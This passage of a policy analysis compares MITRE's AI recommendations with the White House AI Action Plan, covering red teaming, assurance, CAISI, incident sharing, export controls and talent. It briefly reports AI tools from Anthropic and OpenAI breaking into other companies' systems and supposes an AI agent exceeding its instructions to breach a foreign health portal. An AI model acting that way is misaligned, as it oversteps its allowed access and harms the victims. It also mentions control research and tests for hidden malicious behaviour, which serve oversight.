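| Red teaming | Mandatory before federal purchase of high-risk systems | Absent | Continuous, as part of a research program |
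| Alignment research | More federal money | Absent | Absent |
| Auditability | Executive order | Voluntary-sounding "standards and practices" | Absent |
| Disclosure of training data and foundation models | Executive order | Absent | Absent |
| Four-step assurance process | Required, with an AI Assurance Plan | Cited in a footnote | Proposed as a subject of research |
| NIST AI RMF | Basis for assurance | Absent | Basis for assurance research |
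| Sharing of incidents | Through an AI-ISAC | In general terms | Research to support such centers |

MITRE's March 2025 advice used the word "alignment" only in phrases about matching AI to national priorities. It did not mention red teaming, although MITRE had devoted a whole memo to it eight months earlier. Auditability kept its own heading, and MITRE still wrote that people should be able to see how AI systems work and reach decisions. But MITRE no longer asked the president to order anything, and it dropped the duty on developers to disclose their training data.

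In March, MITRE kept some of its July ideas but put them in different words. It still wanted to monitor "adversarial AI tradecraft", a phrase from the July memo on regulation, and to have the law separate legitimate research from malicious use. It continued to promote assurance, now as a way to speed up adoption "with minimal federal footprint". It also used "lean" as a term of praise five times, which it had not done in the July memos.

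In March, MITRE also dropped two ideas from August. It suggested giving the existing National Science and Technology Council a larger role in place of the S&T Competitiveness Council. It wrote at length about schools, retraining and apprenticeships but made no proposal for attracting foreign scientists, although it had said in August that domestic workers could not meet the need.

### A changed view or a different audience

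MITRE may have become less favorable to compulsory rules. The White House had not prevented it from proposing them. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on any AI topic and listed assurance, risks, regulation and safety standards among its examples. Lack of space is also an unconvincing explanation for leaving out compulsory rules, since MITRE had three times as many pages as it used for its July memo on regulation.

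MITRE may instead have held much the same views and put forward the ones this White House was likely to accept. According to the request, Biden's order had hampered innovation with burdensome requirements, so the White House was unlikely to accept a proposal for another order on disclosure. MITRE also depends on federal contracts, which gave it another reason to avoid conflict with the administration.

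MITRE's earlier advice favors this second explanation, at least on adoption. In its July 2023 response to the Biden White House on a national AI strategy, MITRE (2023) had already complained about slow adoption and "excessive risk aversion", asked for protection for people who made informed decisions that turned out badly, and expected the strategy to work mainly through voluntary collaboration. These positions were not new in March 2025. But the 2023 response also had a section on using AI to reduce unequal treatment in areas such as healthcare, a subject that MITRE left out of its advice to Trump.

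The May response is a useful comparison because it answered a different question from the same administration. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence ...* (2025) asked which research the government should fund because industry probably would not, and mentioned standards, security and reliability. Eleven weeks after its March submission, MITRE again recommended continuous red teaming of public and commercial AI systems, a network of assurance laboratories and information-sharing centers. It even proposed "targeted regulation" for sufficiently serious threats from foreign AI. So MITRE had not abandoned these ideas in March or considered them impossible to raise with Trump's officials.

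The test is complicated by a change of authors between the March and May responses. The Center for Data-Driven Policy led the March response, according to MITRE. Garris, Robbins and colleagues wrote the May response, *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*. Two of them, Douglas Robbins and Ozgur Eris, had helped write the four-step assurance process, so assurance may have returned partly because specialists in it worked on the May response.

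It is harder to explain why MITRE did not ask for alignment research, since a plan for research that industry neglects was an obvious place to do so. It came close when it proposed research to ensure that systems "exhibit intended behaviors" and test environments that would give warning as AI became more intelligent and autonomous. But it justified the test environments as a way to speed up industrial competition and stay ahead of adversaries, whereas in 2024 it had also worried about dangerous behavior arising in the systems themselves.

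The evidence that MITRE's position stayed the same is therefore stronger for adoption and assurance than for mandatory requirements and alignment. In its two responses, MITRE neither retracted nor repeated its 2024 proposals for mandatory red teaming and disclosure, so it is unclear from the documents whether it still supported them.

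## Where the AI Action Plan agrees with MITRE and where it departs

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after MITRE's March submission. The plan includes several things MITRE had asked for, such as an AI-ISAC, more work on evaluating AI and a push for agencies to use it, but omits almost every mandatory rule MITRE proposed in 2024. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the contents as nonbinding goals, so the plan's effect depends on the orders, memoranda and contracts that followed.

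### The argument for speed

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compared AI to the space race. They reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Because private companies do most of the building, they argued, the government helps most by removing obstacles, including regulations, slow permits for data centers and a shortage of electricity. They warned that the US would lose its lead under burdensome rules, and quoted Vice President Vance's argument that such rules unfairly benefit incumbents. They told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI funding from states whose laws might make that funding less effective.

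MITRE would have agreed with much of this in March 2025. Like MITRE, the White House thought the main problem was slow adoption in large organizations rather than a lack of good models. It blamed complicated regulation, distrust of the technology, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. The AI Action Plan also concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

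MITRE had used the same facts to argue for assurance. Both sides therefore accepted that testing can speed up adoption, but differed over whether the government should require it. The AI Action Plan's argument against burdensome rules depends on how much time compulsory tests would take and how far a serious failure would set the country back, but it gives no estimate of either.

### Ordered disclosure and voluntary testing

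In July 2024 MITRE wanted an executive order that would require developers to keep audit records and disclose their training data and foundation models. The AI Action Plan has no equivalent; its closest provision would require federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use. The White House wanted CAISI to test the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

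The administration was willing to impose requirements elsewhere. To stop criminals from ordering dangerous genetic material, it proposed requiring every research institution that receives federal money to use suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It wanted this requirement enforced because it did not trust voluntary promises. MITRE had proposed similar leverage over AI companies that want federal contracts.

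Voluntary testing did produce results. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, so that testers could see what the models could do when they did not refuse.

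Trump went further on 2 June 2026, after some hesitation. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back over worries about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works as follows:

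1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

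A developer can decline to take part, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

The administration settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers had to guess which models it covered. In September the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records, but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

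MITRE's plan for compulsory red teaming covered only high-risk systems that an executive agency wanted to acquire. The order goes further in one respect, because it lets the government examine powerful models that no agency intends to buy. But the benchmark measures only hacking ability, and outsiders cannot tell how demanding it is or what happens when a model does badly. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules about who takes part and what follows from a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asked for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and contradictory views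 on regulation undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI at all.

### Testing what agencies buy

The main federal rules on agencies' own use of AI predate the plan. On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, the director of OMB, replaced Biden's M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025). He told agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers and publish strategies for using more AI, but he kept much of the Biden structure, including chief AI officers, public inventories of AI uses and minimum practices for the riskiest systems, which he called "high-impact AI". Agencies must stop using a high-impact system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks.

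MITRE wanted independent testers to examine such a system before the agency bought it. Suppose tests show that ClaimSort, a hypothetical program, misses 9 percent of urgent claims with handwritten evidence. Under MITRE's rule, the agency would learn this while it could still refuse to buy, but under Vought's it might find out after signing the contract, when its managers have a reason to make the purchase work. Vought's rule does require the agency to fix the problem or stop using ClaimSort, whereas MITRE didn't say what must happen once a problem is found.

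How well this works depends on who judges the risk. To speed up decisions, Vought told agencies to let officials at various levels accept risks on the agency's behalf. An official who wants ClaimSort might also decide that its failures are tolerable. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, which other policies govern, whereas MITRE wanted red teaming in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies too.

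Vought recommended that purchasing contracts prevent dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing in more detail and favors American products.

The Action Plan added a different kind of condition, that the government contract only with developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". OMB turned this into contract requirements in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. MITRE had argued that federal purchasing gives the president influence over private companies, and the administration used that influence to demand political neutrality. Neutrality is harder to test than ClaimSort's error rate. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank,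 Caleb Withers pointed out that people disagree about what counts as bias. He added that a model can pick up political tendencies from its training data without the developer choosing them.

Most of the plan's other measures for agencies promote adoption. Every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model would get access and training as far as practicable, and agencies would choose models from a common purchasing system. NIST would publish guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, so agencies get some of the independent evidence that MITRE wanted, though they would still have to test the model in their own settings.

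The White House asked the Director of National Intelligence to publish an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies. This is the plan's closest match to MITRE's idea of assurance, but it applies only to those agencies. The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which MITRE had proposed as the basis for assurance for everyone.

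### Sharing incidents

Like MITRE, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, and critical infrastructure operators would use it to share information about AI security threats. MITRE's July 2024 proposal was broader because it also covered unintentional failures. The AI Action Plan deals with failures under incident response instead. Agencies would add AI to their existing cyber incident playbooks, and their security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers. The response strategy MITRE proposed in March 2025 was narrower and covered only attacks.

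Officials were still developing the AI-ISAC in February 2026. Trump's June order created a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It would help a bank patch its systems before someone attacked them with AI, but it is not designed to collect reports of AI systems that misbehave.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign government's health data portal, and the government doesn't find out for three months. The White House's AI-ISAC would probably not shorten that delay, because it would serve American infrastructure and focus on security threats. MITRE's broader definition of an incident would cover an agent that exceeded its instructions, but someone at the company would still have to notice the breach and choose to report it. MITRE's existing incident service anonymizes the reports it passes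 on, so even a participating government might not recognize itself as the victim.

Sharing incident reports could help other developers more than victims. Anthropic and OpenAI both had tools that broke into other companies' systems, so an early report from one might have led the other to check its own safeguards. Victims need a rule requiring developers to notify them by a deadline. Neither MITRE's nor the White House's proposal for an AI-ISAC included such a rule.

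### CAISI, research and MITRE's new centers

MITRE wanted a new body, the NAICE, to coordinate AI policy. The White House relied mainly on CAISI, which the Commerce Department had made out of Biden's AI Safety Institute. Under the plan, CAISI would test American and Chinese models, help agencies with evaluations and contribute to incident response. In 2026 it lost much of its independence:

- In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed this partly to hostility toward Anthropic.
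- In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation.
- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, also according to Transformer.
- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.
- By November the center still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. PBS gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

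Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Representative Khanna, a Democrat, demanded reasons for the removals and the ban on publishing (Khanna, 2026). The plan had left room for secrecy, since it called for publishing evaluations of Chinese models only "as appropriate". MITRE's advice to publish red-teaming reports "where appropriate" had the same weakness. The June order also gave the NSA the decision about which models to cover, although the plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models.

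On research, the plan is closer to MITRE's 2024 advice than to its March submission, which had dropped the request for alignment funding. The White House proposed a program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its output. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if its goals are wrong, and robustness research aims to make it withstand inputs designed to mislead it. Together they cover a good part of what MITRE meant by making AI act as people intend. The White House justified the work on defense grounds and did not discuss systems that develop dangerous goals of their own, a risk that had worried MITRE in 2024.

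MITRE gained directly from the plan's implementation. In December 2025 NIST described its award for the two centers run by MITRE as carrying forward the plan's recommendations. Both centers will develop AI agents, and MITRE said they would use ATLAS and its own AI laboratory. The centers are also meant to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI, which is part of assurance. But they build and evaluate tools for two sectors, while the NAICE would have helped regulators in every sector coordinate.

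### Allies, chips and foreign talent

MITRE and the White House both saw China as the main competitor and wanted to work with allies against it. In August 2024 MITRE proposed that allies share the cost of research and coordinate their chip subsidies. The White House mainly wanted allies to buy American technology and enforce American restrictions. On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order to support exports of complete packages, from chips and models to applications. The Commerce Department started the export program in October 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

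In the CNAS commentary, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between seeking "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies and would respond better to partnerships that protect their sovereignty. The joint research MITRE proposed might therefore suit them better than a sale, though it would take longer to set up.

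In March 2025, MITRE objected to export controls based on fixed lists of restricted products and wanted rules that follow current intelligence. The AI Action Plan proposed both to extend such lists to more components of chipmaking machines and to use intelligence and location checks to find out where advanced chips end up. Allies that sold China what American companies could not would face tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Trump later loosened the controls, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power.

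The plan is closer to MITRE on intelligence. It calls for more information about foreign AI projects, regular comparisons of how quickly rival militaries adopt AI, and tests of Chinese models for hidden malicious behavior. MITRE's AI S&TI also combined monitoring of adversaries with continuous testing. The White House assigned much of the testing to CAISI. In August 2026, Khanna complained that the center was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

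The plan does not mention visas or immigration. Its proposals on workers cover retraining, apprenticeships, tax-free training and jobs that data centers need, such as electrician. This matches MITRE's March submission but not its August memo, which also sought foreign scientists. In September 2025 Trump moved further from that memo by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Sam Howell of CNAS thought it made sense to train more people to use AI but wrote that the country still needs more of the engineers and scientists who build it. The plan would have federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers, but it does not identify where the additional people would come from.

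### Whether MITRE influenced the plan

This overlap does not show that MITRE was the source. The plan does not name MITRE, and its 30 footnotes cite only laws, government documents and a speech by Vance. The White House received more than 10,000 responses to its request for ideas. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the main drafter. Ball's account or the working drafts would be better evidence of the plan's sources than similar wording.

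Other groups could make the same claim. The Special Competitive Studies Project and the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal panel of outside experts, gave similar advice. Michael Depp wrote that his think tank, CNAS, had sent the administration a similar recommendation on Chinese models in March 2025. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, asked for policies to keep powerful systems reliable and under human control. Mark Kennedy, in a submission on the Boston Global Forum's website, asked for research on interpretability and alignment. That makes his submission a possible source for the plan's research program, and a better fit than MITRE's March submission. A private organization was already using the name AI-ISAC before MITRE proposed a federal AI-ISAC.

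The plan does not include Federal Frontier Labs, legal protection for organizations that adopt AI early, or computing pods to be installed within a year. These are among MITRE's more distinctive ideas, so including them would have been better evidence of influence. If the drafters had worked from MITRE's submission, they would probably have kept at least one. They may still have read it and found support for things they already wanted to do.
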